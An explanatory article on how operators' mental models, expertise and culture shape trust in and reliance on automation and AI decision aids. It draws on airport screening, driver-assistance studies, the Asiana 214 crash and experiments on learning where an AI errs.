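# How Operators' Mental Models, Competence and Culture Shape Trust in Automation and AI

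## Trust, reliance and mental models: the basic ideas

Human factors researchers study how people work with machines and tools. Those who study trust in automation ask when people follow an automated system, when they override it, and whether they choose the right occasions for each. Early work dealt largely with industrial process control and aviation, but the same issues now arise with AI systems that suggest diagnoses or answer questions in ordinary language. Whether people follow a system depends partly on its reliability and partly on what they believe it does, how well they could do the task themselves, and what their society and workplace have led them to expect of machines.

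An airport security screener looks at X-ray images of cabin bags and must mark each one as acceptable or not. Suppose a program that analyses the same image indicates that a bag holds a prohibited item, but the screener cannot see one. The screener must then decide whether to rely on the program. Stopping the bag wastes time if the program is wrong, but passing it may let a weapon such as a knife onto an aircraft if the program is right.

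The screener is the *operator*, the person who uses or supervises an automated system and can accept, correct or override it, not the airport or the company that installed it. The program is a *decision aid*, a system that recommends a judgment or action for a person to accept or reject. A screener who has noticed that the aid often flags hair dryers may reasonably wave the bag through if it contains one, relying on a belief about how the aid behaves.

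### Mental models

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of a system, used to explain what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. The idea took its modern form in several works published in 1983. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued in his book *Mental Models* that people reason by building and manipulating models of a situation rather than by applying formal logic. His account predicted systematic reasoning errors that experiments later confirmed, according to AURA Lab's *mental models*. Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited a collection, also titled *Mental Models*, on how people understand physical and technical systems. In a chapter of that collection, Donald Norman distinguished the system itself, a designer's or teacher's conceptual model of it, and the user's mental model, which he described as messy and incomplete.

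Researchers soon began to use the term "mental model" loosely. In *On Looking into the Black Box* (1985; published as a journal article in 1986), Rouse and Morris complained that process control researchers used it for everything an operator knows, so their research could only conclude that people have to know something to do their jobs. They proposed defining mental models by what they allow a person to do: describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and why it is in its present state, and predict its future states. They conceded that even this definition does not fully separate mental models from knowledge in general.

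Mental models differ in depth. A *functional model* is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, while a *structural model* is knowledge of how it works inside. The screener who expects false alarms from hair dryers has a functional model. A colleague who knows that the program learned from labelled images of earlier bags, and may therefore miss an object unlike any of them, has part of a structural model. The colleague can guess how the aid will handle an object that neither of them has seen it handle before, though the functional model may serve just as well on an ordinary shift.

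Either kind of mental model can leave out how a system fails. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of eight panel operators in the petrochemical industry, carried out with the psychologist Gary Klein. The researchers first defined a mental model as an understanding of how something works. After the study, they expanded the definition to include how it fails and what workarounds are available. The sample was small, but the addition matters because failures are when operators have to make decisions. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people do and say.

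### What trust rests on

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, since a screener who could open every bag instantly and without effort would not need to trust an automated aid. Lee and See argue that trust guides people most when a system is too complex to fully understand and no procedure covers the situation.

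Some philosophers argue that people cannot trust machines, because trust requires a partner capable of goodwill or of honouring a commitment. On this view, the screener merely relies on the aid, as one relies on a chair. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that even if the philosophers are right about machines, that does not settle how people treat them. In one experiment they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

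Lee and See group the information that supports trust into three categories. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably it has done so. *Process* is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use. A screener might trust the aid because it has caught weapons all month (performance), because its method of analysing images seems sound (process), or because its makers designed it for the cabin bags the screener is checking (purpose).

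People also infer one basis of trust from another. They take a good record as a sign of a sound method, and they use a known purpose to predict performance. Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases but can collapse quickly when it has only one. Much of Lee and See's evidence for this, however, comes from relationships between people.

Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie, in *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, connect these bases to mental models by treating performance, process and purpose as an operator's models of what the automation is doing, how, and why. Performance corresponds roughly to a functional model and process to a structural one. They propose that trust becomes more appropriate as the operator's model comes closer to the designer's, and that designers can help through *transparency*, the degree to which a system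 shows what a person needs to know to predict its behaviour. They present this as a framework that experiments have yet to validate.

Prediction was already central to one of the first papers on trust in machines, which Bonnie Muir published in 1987. Muir adapted a theory about couples by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. In that theory, trust begins with predictability, when one partner can anticipate what the other will do. It moves on to dependability, a judgment about the partner's character, and ends in faith that the partner can be relied on in new situations. Muir argued that an operator's trust in a machine grows through similar stages. The operator watches the machine, learns to predict what it will do, and trusts it more as those predictions prove correct.

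Lee and See report that Muir's later work with Neville Moray, in 1996, found that trust could instead begin with faith, followed by dependability and then predictability. The operators had read a description of what the automation was for and began with high trust in its purpose. Lee and See resolve the conflict with Muir's earlier sequence by treating the three as different kinds of evidence, any of which may come first. This seems the better reading, since people often use a system because of its description or reputation before they have seen it do anything. Muir's link between prediction and sound trust still holds, because an operator who can predict where a machine will go wrong knows when not to trust it.

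### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Reliance* is the behaviour of following a system or delegating to it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this scheme, and many other factors can affect behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A screener who distrusts the aid may still stop every bag it flags because the employer's rules require it. Reliance also depends on *self-confidence*, an operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system.

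*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. When trust exceeds capability, people tend to rely on the system where they should not. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. When trust falls short of capability, people reject useful help, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

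A person whose trust in an aid is right on average can still rely on it too much for some tasks and too little for others. Suppose the aid detects nearly all guns but only half of ceramic knives. A screener who trusts it moderately for both will follow it too little for guns and too much for knives. Lee and See say that trust has high functional specificity when it distinguishes between a system's functions. A related term, *error boundary*, is the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A screener who knows that line can decide for each bag whether to rely on the aid.

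Automation bias and algorithm aversion are two errors of reliance. *Automation bias* is following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the screener might stop a harmless bag because the aid flagged it, or miss a visible knife because the aid did not flag it. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated flight tasks in which people made more errors of both kinds with automated recommendations than without them. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a system's advice when the evidence favours following it.

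Under the last clause of that definition, a screener who overrules the aid and turns out to be wrong has not necessarily shown aversion, since they may have had good grounds. Similarly, a person with no other information who follows an aid that is right nine times in ten will sometimes be wrong, but would do worse by ignoring it.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Two operators with the same aid and the same experience of it can trust it differently. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir gave the standard account of this variation in 2015. They reviewed 127 studies published between 2002 and 2013 and divided trust into three layers.

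*Dispositional trust* is a person's general readiness to trust automation before meeting a particular system. Zhang et al. summarise it as an enduring tendency influenced by culture, age, gender and personality. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances of use, including external factors such as workload, task difficulty, risks and the organisation, and internal factors such as the operator's mood, self-confidence and expertise in the subject. *Learned trust* comes from what the operator knows about the system. Part of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation and the operator's experience with similar machines, and the rest develops as the operator watches the system perform.

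National culture thus affects trust mainly through disposition, and workplace culture affects it through the situation. Competence is also part of the situation, because a skilled screener, unlike a tired novice, can do the job well without the aid. Understanding and expectations belong to learned trust. These categories overlap. For example, the belief that computers hardly ever make mistakes is an expectation about the new aid, but it may also be part of the person's disposition if they have held it for decades.

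The influence of disposition is easy to overrate. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45, in England, between people's readiness to trust other people and their readiness to trust automation. Each therefore explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other, and a study in Germany and Singapore found weaker links. A trusting disposition also doesn't necessarily lead to careless supervision. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who sorted participants by a questionnaire on complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures and those with low scores detected 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using. Disposition also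 matters less as people gain experience of a system, according to Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*.

### How researchers measure trust

The most common way to measure trust is a questionnaire. The *Checklist of Trust between People and Automation*, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 statements, such as "The system is reliable", and respondents rate their agreement with each, often on a seven-point scale. Everett and colleagues point out that it also includes "The system has integrity", so a single score mixes a judgment of performance with something closer to a moral judgment. Kohn and colleagues add that occasional ratings reduce a changing attitude to one number, and that many researchers write their own questions without validating them first.

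Others measure behaviour, which, as *Measuring trust* notes, researchers often regard as more objective and less obtrusive. The experimenters in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* used both methods. They gave participants the checklist and also computed two percentages from their decisions:

- Compliance = bags the participant rejected after the aid flagged them ÷ all bags the aid flagged
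- Reliance = bags the participant passed after the aid cleared them ÷ all bags the aid cleared

("Reliance" in the wider sense covers both.) Such figures measure how often people agree with an aid, which can be a misleading guide to how well they use it. Suppose an aid flags 100 bags, 80 of which hold a prohibited item. One screener stops exactly those 80. Another stops 80 of the 100 at random, and on average stops 64 dangerous bags and 16 harmless ones and lets 16 dangerous bags through. Both screeners have a compliance rate of 80%.

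Agreement also doesn't show whether the advice had any effect, since a person may have reached the same answer alone. Many experimenters therefore have participants answer without help, then see the advice, then answer again. A switch to the aid's answer is evidence that the advice influenced them. Experimenters who know the correct answers can also count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies since 2018 that measured reliance on AI in this stricter way, and 20 of them had participants answer both before and after seeing the advice.

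Researchers can also use physiological measures. In a study of automated vehicles, Zhang et al. recorded heart activity and skin conductance alongside questionnaires and behaviour. Kohn and colleagues see the appeal of measures that do not rely on people's unreliable introspection, but find that these methods have their own weaknesses.

Trust ratings often do not match behaviour. The article *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study in which the two were closely related and others in which they diverged. In one of the studies that found a divergence, by Schmitt and colleagues, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot. Their stated trust differed so much from their use of its answers that the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

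The gap between trust and reliance runs in both directions. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the stakes worry them. They also cite a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) offers an explanation from interviews with students, who trusted human experts more but turned to AI more. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge but found AI socially easier to approach. The interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they suggest that people judge the source when asked about trust, while their decision to use it also depends on convenience and embarrassment.

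A questionnaire also usually measures trust in a system as a whole, whereas people rely on it case by case. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A simple rate of agreement does not show this either, as the example of the screener who stops bags at random illustrates. Even the 22 stricter studies are limited, because 20 of them tested novices. Goroza and Miller (2025) observe that pilots and industrial operators are trained in what their systems can and cannot do, whereas members of the public often are not. Results from one group may therefore not hold for the other.

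## How operators form a picture of a system, and how it goes wrong

Airline pilots take courses on the aircraft they fly. But many drivers get an assistance system because it comes with a new car and learn about it as they go, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both groups build their mental models from instruction, comparison with devices they already know, displays, and experience. Each source leaves gaps, mostly about states the system seldom enters.

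### Instruction

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, compared teaching people only which buttons to press with teaching them what happens inside the machine as well. Forty participants learned to operate a small panel of switches, buttons and lights to make one light flash. Half learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

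The other half first studied a description of the panel as the controls of a "phaser bank" on the *Star Trek* starship. In it, power flows through an energy booster into two accumulators, a selector connects one accumulator to the phasers, and lights show whether some of the parts are working. This group had to answer every question correctly on a test of the description before moving on. Both groups then had the same training in the procedures. They took two tests that day and a third about a week later.

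| | With the description | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Available shortcuts taken after a week | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Participants took an average of 1,141 seconds to learn the description, and it saved about 760 seconds of training, so its benefits came mainly after training. It helped participants skip needless steps that Kieras and Bovair had put into some procedures, such as pressing the firing button when the booster's light was off. Participants who knew that all power passed through the booster could tell that firing would fail and report the fault at once.

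The description also made participants more likely to fail to press the firing button when they should have, because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This mistake accounted for 28% of errors in the group that studied the description, but only 5% in the rote group. The rote group made more errors overall, but the group with the description still made this mistake about three times as often.

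In a second experiment, participants had to work out the procedures while thinking aloud. Those with the description deduced the steps from it. The others found similarly correct procedures by trial and error, with much more effort. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if the user can infer from it what to do. The knowledge can be shallow, or even fictional, as it was here, and people make telephone calls without any. Kieras added in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that information about a system's overall function and general principles was not important.

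This narrows the case for teaching structural models. Telling an airport screener that a decision aid is a neural network will not help unless the screener can use that fact to work out which bags the aid is likely to misjudge. The experiment also had only ten possible situations, and few real systems are so easy to describe completely.

Even a little instruction can help drivers. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. *The Impact of Drivers Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, a simulator study of 78 drivers by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, found that a modest amount of information about what ACC does and its limits produced large differences in understanding and then in performance. Owners' manuals contain such information, but many drivers find them too technical and do not use them.

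### Analogy, displays and the behaviour of the system

People also bring beliefs from elsewhere. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, combined four studies of how drivers understand automation:

- an online survey of about 2,000 drivers in Germany, Spain, the United States and China
- seven months of data from 132 vehicles in Sweden, with interviews of 12 drivers
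- road trials with 20 people near San Francisco and 16 in Gothenburg, in which researchers simulated the automation (a "Wizard of Oz" method, where a hidden person does the work of the machine)

Drivers in these studies organised their understanding around three questions: when they could use the system, what the vehicle would do, and what they themselves had to do. Novakazi identified six influences on their answers. Preconceptions, previous experiences, perceived safety and trust affect what drivers expect to see. The other two influences are the vehicle's behaviour and the information drivers get from displays, sounds and movement.

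Participants understood new systems by comparing them with earlier ones. One described adaptive cruise control as "a more complicated version of cruise control". That comparison helps a driver set the speed but not understand what the sensors cannot detect. Some systems do not respond to stationary objects, a limit that often appears only in the manual. News and conversation can also mislead. Another participant was sure they had read that a system worked well in cities, although it was a prototype that existed only for the study.

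Displays show drivers which functions are on and when to take over, but they are less useful for learning what the system would do in another state. Many drivers in the Gothenburg trial struggled to see why there were two levels of automation. Drivers also judged the system by how the car moved. When it slowed smoothly to let another vehicle merge, one participant said that the system "saw the car". A hidden person was doing the driving, so the participant had credited the automation with an ability it had not demonstrated.

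Novakazi describes the process as a loop in which drivers interpret what the car does based on what they already believe, then revise that belief when something unexpected happens. A false belief can therefore last as long as nothing contradicts it. This account is plausible, but the six influences rest mainly on interviews with 48 people, since the survey contributed only to the question of when drivers use the systems, and Novakazi did not measure how much each influence matters.

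### What experience corrects

In a driving-simulator study published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems tested how well experience corrects a mistaken first idea of a system. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports this study and another on real roads. In the simulator study, 51 drivers received one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control (ACC) system. The first was correct and included the situations the system could not handle. The second was idealised and left these out, while the third warned of additional problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

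Experience moved both misinformed groups' beliefs towards those of the correctly informed group. Drivers given the idealised description learned of the system's problems by encountering them, while drivers given the excessive warnings gradually stopped believing in problems they never encountered.

As the drivers with the idealised description corrected their picture of the system, their trust fell steadily and did not recover. Trust rose among the correctly informed drivers, who met the same failures but knew about them in advance. It also rose among the over-warned drivers, from a lower starting point. Failures thus seem to damage trust much less when they fit a person's mental model than when they come as a surprise.

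The drivers also worked on a visual task throughout each drive, and Beggiato used how fast they completed it as a sign of how much attention they thought they could spare. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description began to do so only after the system had failed in such a situation.

Experience also removed some true beliefs. In the road study, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust and skill levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. Limits they had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. A driver who never meets a problem cannot tell from experience whether the warning was false or the problem is rare. Beggiato recommends reminding drivers of system limits from time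 to time.

Another remedy is to let people experience rare cases safely. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) had drivers use adaptive cruise control in four simulator sessions. One group faced only routine situations at the edge of what the system could do, while the other also faced rare ones. Drivers' understanding improved with exposure, and Goldin, in *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, reports that those who had faced the rare events understood the system better.

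### Mode errors and automation surprises

Rare states are especially troublesome in systems with several modes, because the same action can have different effects in each. A *mode error* is an action that suits the mode a person thinks the system is in but not the mode it is actually in. For example, a driver might let go of the wheel, believing that automatic steering is on, when only the speed control is active.

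Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied such errors among airline pilots in the early 1990s, using pilots' own reports, observations of training and a simulator study of 20 pilots. Experienced pilots handled routine tasks well. When they had difficulty, it was largely because they lost track of the active mode or did not fully understand how the modes worked together. These problems mattered most in unusual situations when time was short. Sarter and Woods called the result an *automation surprise*: the aircraft does something its crew did not expect, or does not do something they were counting on.

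Pilots are prone to these surprises because cockpit automation can change mode without a direct command. For instance, it may switch when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude or when a pilot moves a lever for some other reason. Pilots who remember only the modes they selected will then be wrong about the current one, unless they notice the change on a display.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), attributes the accident partly to the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic".

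The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777, supervised by an instructor who was on his first flight in that role. A third pilot was observing. The aircraft was too high on approach, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft towards the altitude the crew has set, which was above them, so the autopilot began to climb.

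The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This was a natural way to stop the climb, but it also switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to maintain a chosen speed, to a mode called HOLD. In this mode, the autothrottle leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed it.

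From then on, nothing was controlling the speed. All three pilots later told investigators they had believed the autothrottle would engage automatically and maintain the selected approach speed of 137 knots, according to *Automation exceptions and flight path management* by Roger Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator on the case. The belief had a basis in fact, since the 777 has a "wakeup" feature that normally engages the autothrottle when the speed falls too low, but the feature does not work in HOLD.

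At 500 feet, the speed happened to be right and the aircraft was only slightly too high. But the engines were still at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed to descend at about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing, but continued. The speed fell to 109 knots, and the supervising pilot pushed the thrust levers forward too late for the aircraft to climb away.

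Training and Boeing's manual had sustained the false belief. A demonstration of the wakeup feature in simulator training left the captain "astonished" that the aircraft would do this, according to the aviation publisher Informa Markets. Neither the demonstration nor the training slides indicated that HOLD prevents wakeup. Cox calls the manual "less than clear" on the point.

The design also made the exception hard to guess. Wakeup would have worked if the autothrottle had been fully disconnected, but it did not work while the autothrottle was still connected and in HOLD. Someone reasoning from general knowledge of machines would probably expect a connected system to offer at least as much protection as a disconnected one.

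Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning one back on. This practice could also hide a gap in their knowledge, because a crew that completed it would have had its speed protected without learning about HOLD. On this flight, the two switches were not off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots.

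An Asiana instructor who had run into the exception himself had taught it to his students, including this pilot. Two other pilots from the class said they had been told about it, and the pilot admitted that he had not studied the systems well enough, the broadcaster KQED reported. One likely explanation for his ignorance is that a vivid demonstration of the rule made a stronger impression than a spoken warning about its exception. The instructor called the behaviour an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed it that way. FlightGlobal reported that a US government test pilot flying the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, had not understood it either.

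Asiana blamed the crash on the autothrottle's design and a low-speed alert that came too late, while Boeing pointed to the many cues available to the crew (AIN, 2014). The NTSB included the crew's handling of the descent and failure to monitor the speed in the probable cause. It listed the system's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors.

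Boeing has a point. The false belief explains why the pilots left the levers at idle, but they could have seen from the instruments that they were too slow. The speed was below 137 knots for 28 seconds before anyone added power, and Cox himself finds this hard to understand. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy connects the false belief to the poor monitoring, since people who are sure a machine is controlling the speed have less reason to check it.

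### Boeing and Airbus

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, design their automation differently, so their pilots learn to expect different responses to a dangerous command. Kahn and colleagues describe Airbus's limits as "hard" because the automation blocks commands that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing's limits are "soft", meaning that the system warns the pilot, who can override it.

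Accidents have happened when these expectations failed. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to help prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift, but did not explain it well to pilots, leaving them with an incomplete model of the aircraft. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots could override MCAS, but they did not respond to it as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis.

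In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France flight 447, an Airbus flying over the Atlantic, and the autopilot shut off. The aircraft also switched to a backup control mode without its usual stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft and, amid a flurry of alerts, did not recognise what was happening. Kahn and colleagues note that automation had made stalls uncommon, so pilots had little practice with them.

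HOLD mode on the 777 fits Boeing's philosophy, since it lets pilots adjust the engines without first disconnecting the autothrottle. The wakeup feature is closer to Airbus's philosophy, because it intervenes when the pilot has let the speed fall. A pilot who had learned about wakeup could easily have assumed it always applied.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that either philosophy can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains departures from it. That is reasonable advice, but we cannot tell from a few accidents which approach gives pilots better mental models. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and investigators rarely examine flights where a pilot's false belief did no harm.

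### Finding out what an operator believes

Researchers often use questionnaires to test what people know about a system. Questionnaires are quick, and researchers can repeat them to track changes over time, as Beggiato did. But a question about a system's limits may remind people of something they would not have thought of while driving, and a correct answer does not show that they can use the knowledge.

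Kieras and Bovair's experiment illustrates the second problem. In one malfunction, the light for the main accumulator was on but the phasers did not fire. This meant the phasers themselves were broken, so trying the other accumulator was pointless. Everyone who had studied the description had passed a test that included the meaning of that light, yet about 80% of them tried the other accumulator. They seem to have been following a habit from the other procedures.

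*Thinking aloud*, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, can reveal this sort of reasoning. Kieras and Bovair used it to find that one group was deducing the steps and the other was guessing, although both ended up with similar procedures. But people can report only what they are aware of and have time to put into words, and talking may change how they do the task. Their words can also be ambiguous. A driver who says that the car "saw" another vehicle may believe that it understands traffic, or may just be using a convenient expression.

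Interviews after the event avoid the interference but depend on memory. None of the Asiana pilots could remember where the thrust levers had been during the last minutes of the approach. For AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), researchers reduced the delay by asking new owners of cars with ACC to report each week any time the system had confused them. Such reports capture surprises but miss false beliefs that events have not yet contradicted.

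*Prediction tests* come closest to measuring what matters for reliance. The researcher describes a situation and asks what the system will do next. A wrong answer can reveal a gap in a person's understanding before it causes an accident, but a person may also give the right answer for the wrong reason, or know it during the test and forget it under pressure. Behaviour can also show what people expect, as when Beggiato's drivers turned away from their other task because they expected the ACC to have trouble, though drivers may also look up for reasons unrelated to the system.

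A prediction test covers only the states its author thinks to include. To be revealing, a test of the Asiana crew would have had to ask what the autothrottle does in HOLD when the speed falls too low. The head of training at another large 777 operator told the NTSB that he did not think the answer was "widely known at all", so few examiners would have thought to ask.

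## Knowing where a system errs, and when to follow its advice

A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to when an operator should follow its advice, because it averages cases the system handles well with cases it handles badly. Following the advice helps only in the kinds of cases where the system is right more often than the operator.

### When following advice pays

Suppose an airport screener checks 100 bags with a decision aid. On 80 ordinary bags (type A), the aid is right 95% of the time. On 20 bags full of electronics (type B), it is right only 50% of the time. The screener alone is right 75% of the time on both types. The number of correct decisions to expect depends on when the screener follows the aid:

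| What the screener does | Right on type A | Right on type B | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Never follows it | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Follows it only on type A | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| Follows it on only 60 of the type A bags | 72 | 15 | 87 |

Following the aid only on ordinary bags gives a better result than either the screener or the aid could achieve alone. An airport that compared only their overall accuracy would tell the screener always to follow the aid, because the aid is more accurate.

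In the last row, the screener knows that the aid struggles with electronics but also distrusts it on 20 ordinary bags, perhaps because each contains a phone charger. Ignoring the aid on an ordinary bag lowers the chance of a correct decision from 95% to 75%, an average loss of 0.2 correct decisions per bag. Over 20 bags, this cancels four of the five correct decisions gained on electronics, and over 25 it would cancel all five. Knowing roughly where an aid fails can therefore help very little if the operator misjudges which cases are affected.

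To state the rule generally, let *s*ₖ be the probability that the system is right on cases of type *k*, *h*ₖ the probability that the operator alone is right, and *n*ₖ the number of such cases:

- Follow the advice on type *k* if *s*ₖ > *h*ₖ.
- The expected number of correct decisions is then Σ *n*ₖ × max(*s*ₖ, *h*ₖ), added up over all types.

This version treats all errors as equally bad. If they are not, the operator should follow the advice when *s* × *G* − (1 − *s*) × *L* > *V*, where *G* is the gain from following correct advice, *L* is the loss from following wrong advice, and *V* is the expected value of deciding alone. Missing a knife is much worse than searching a harmless bag, so a screener might reasonably check a bag that the aid has cleared, even if the aid is usually more accurate than the screener.

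The rule also assumes that someone can eventually establish the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have overextended calibrated trust to decisions where no one can. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. Calibrated trust in the tool's answer did not help the hiker consider whether to prefer the shorter path, or whether to turn back.

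According to Benk and Sokol, calibration requires knowable answers, a stable standard for judging them, and a settled list of goals and options. Bag screening meets these conditions, since opening the bag shows who was right. Choosing a career doesn't meet them, and an AI adviser may even change what the person wants from a career. The rule therefore doesn't apply to every decision, but it still works for the smaller factual questions that large decisions often contain, such as which path is shorter.

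### How people learn an error boundary

Operators seldom have figures for the system's accuracy on each type of case. Even if a designer explains the system or discloses some of its limits, operators have to learn much of its error boundary from experience. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what makes an error boundary easy to learn.

They hired participants through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line. For each object, an aid called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. Participants could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid on average only if Marvin was more than 80%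 likely to be right, because at 80% the expected gain (4 × 0.8 cents) equals the expected loss (16 × 0.2 cents).

The game randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, so skill at spotting defects did not help. Participants could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. Twenty-five people played each version of the game, and their choices generally got closer to optimal as they played.

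One participant's choices show how this happened. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the participant began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its advice on small blue ones. The participant then learned to override Marvin on the blue ones too, made a mistake on another red one, and realised only after about 45 rounds that colour was irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues call the early belief over-fitted because it covered too few of Marvin's errors. A person who distrusted Marvin on all small objects would have an over-generalised belief, like the screener who distrusts the aid on every bag with a phone charger.

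The researchers varied two properties of the error boundary, one of which was its simplicity, or *parsimony*. Participants earned more when a single combination of features described all of Marvin's errors (for example, red squares) than when it took two (red squares and small circles). They also earned less as the number of visible features grew, since this gave them more possible explanations for each error.

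The other property was consistency. In the most consistent version, Marvin was wrong whenever an object fitted the description and right otherwise. In two less consistent versions, it was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted, but still never wrong on the rest. Participants improved with practice in all three versions, though inconsistency made it harder. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the description and 15% of those that did not. Participants barely improved in this version, and the share who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

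That last result may partly reflect the payoffs. When Marvin was right 85% of the time, accepting its advice earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so even someone who knew the boundary perfectly had little reason to accept, and always pressing "compute" sacrificed almost no earnings. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to exclude people who were not trying. This probably removed some who had tried and failed to learn, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

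Still, the experiments support the main conclusion that two equally accurate systems can lead to different results if people can learn where one fails more easily than where the other does. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate system if its errors are easier to predict.

Operators may find it hard to learn where a system errs, because errors that follow a pattern inside the system can look random to them. For example, a hospital program might fail on patients with a certain trend in their test results, but a doctor who does not see that trend cannot use it to predict the failures. The doctor may also have information that the program lacks, such as whether a patient takes their medicine.

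### Where the errors fall

An error boundary may also conflict with people's ideas of what is difficult. Modern AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard, and people can wrongly assume that a language model that handles a hard question will handle an easier one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks reduce reliance more than failures on hard ones in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

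In one study, 577 US adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

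People bid less when the tool had made more errors, but perhaps the difference was too small. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, an attempt would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only 6 cents. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

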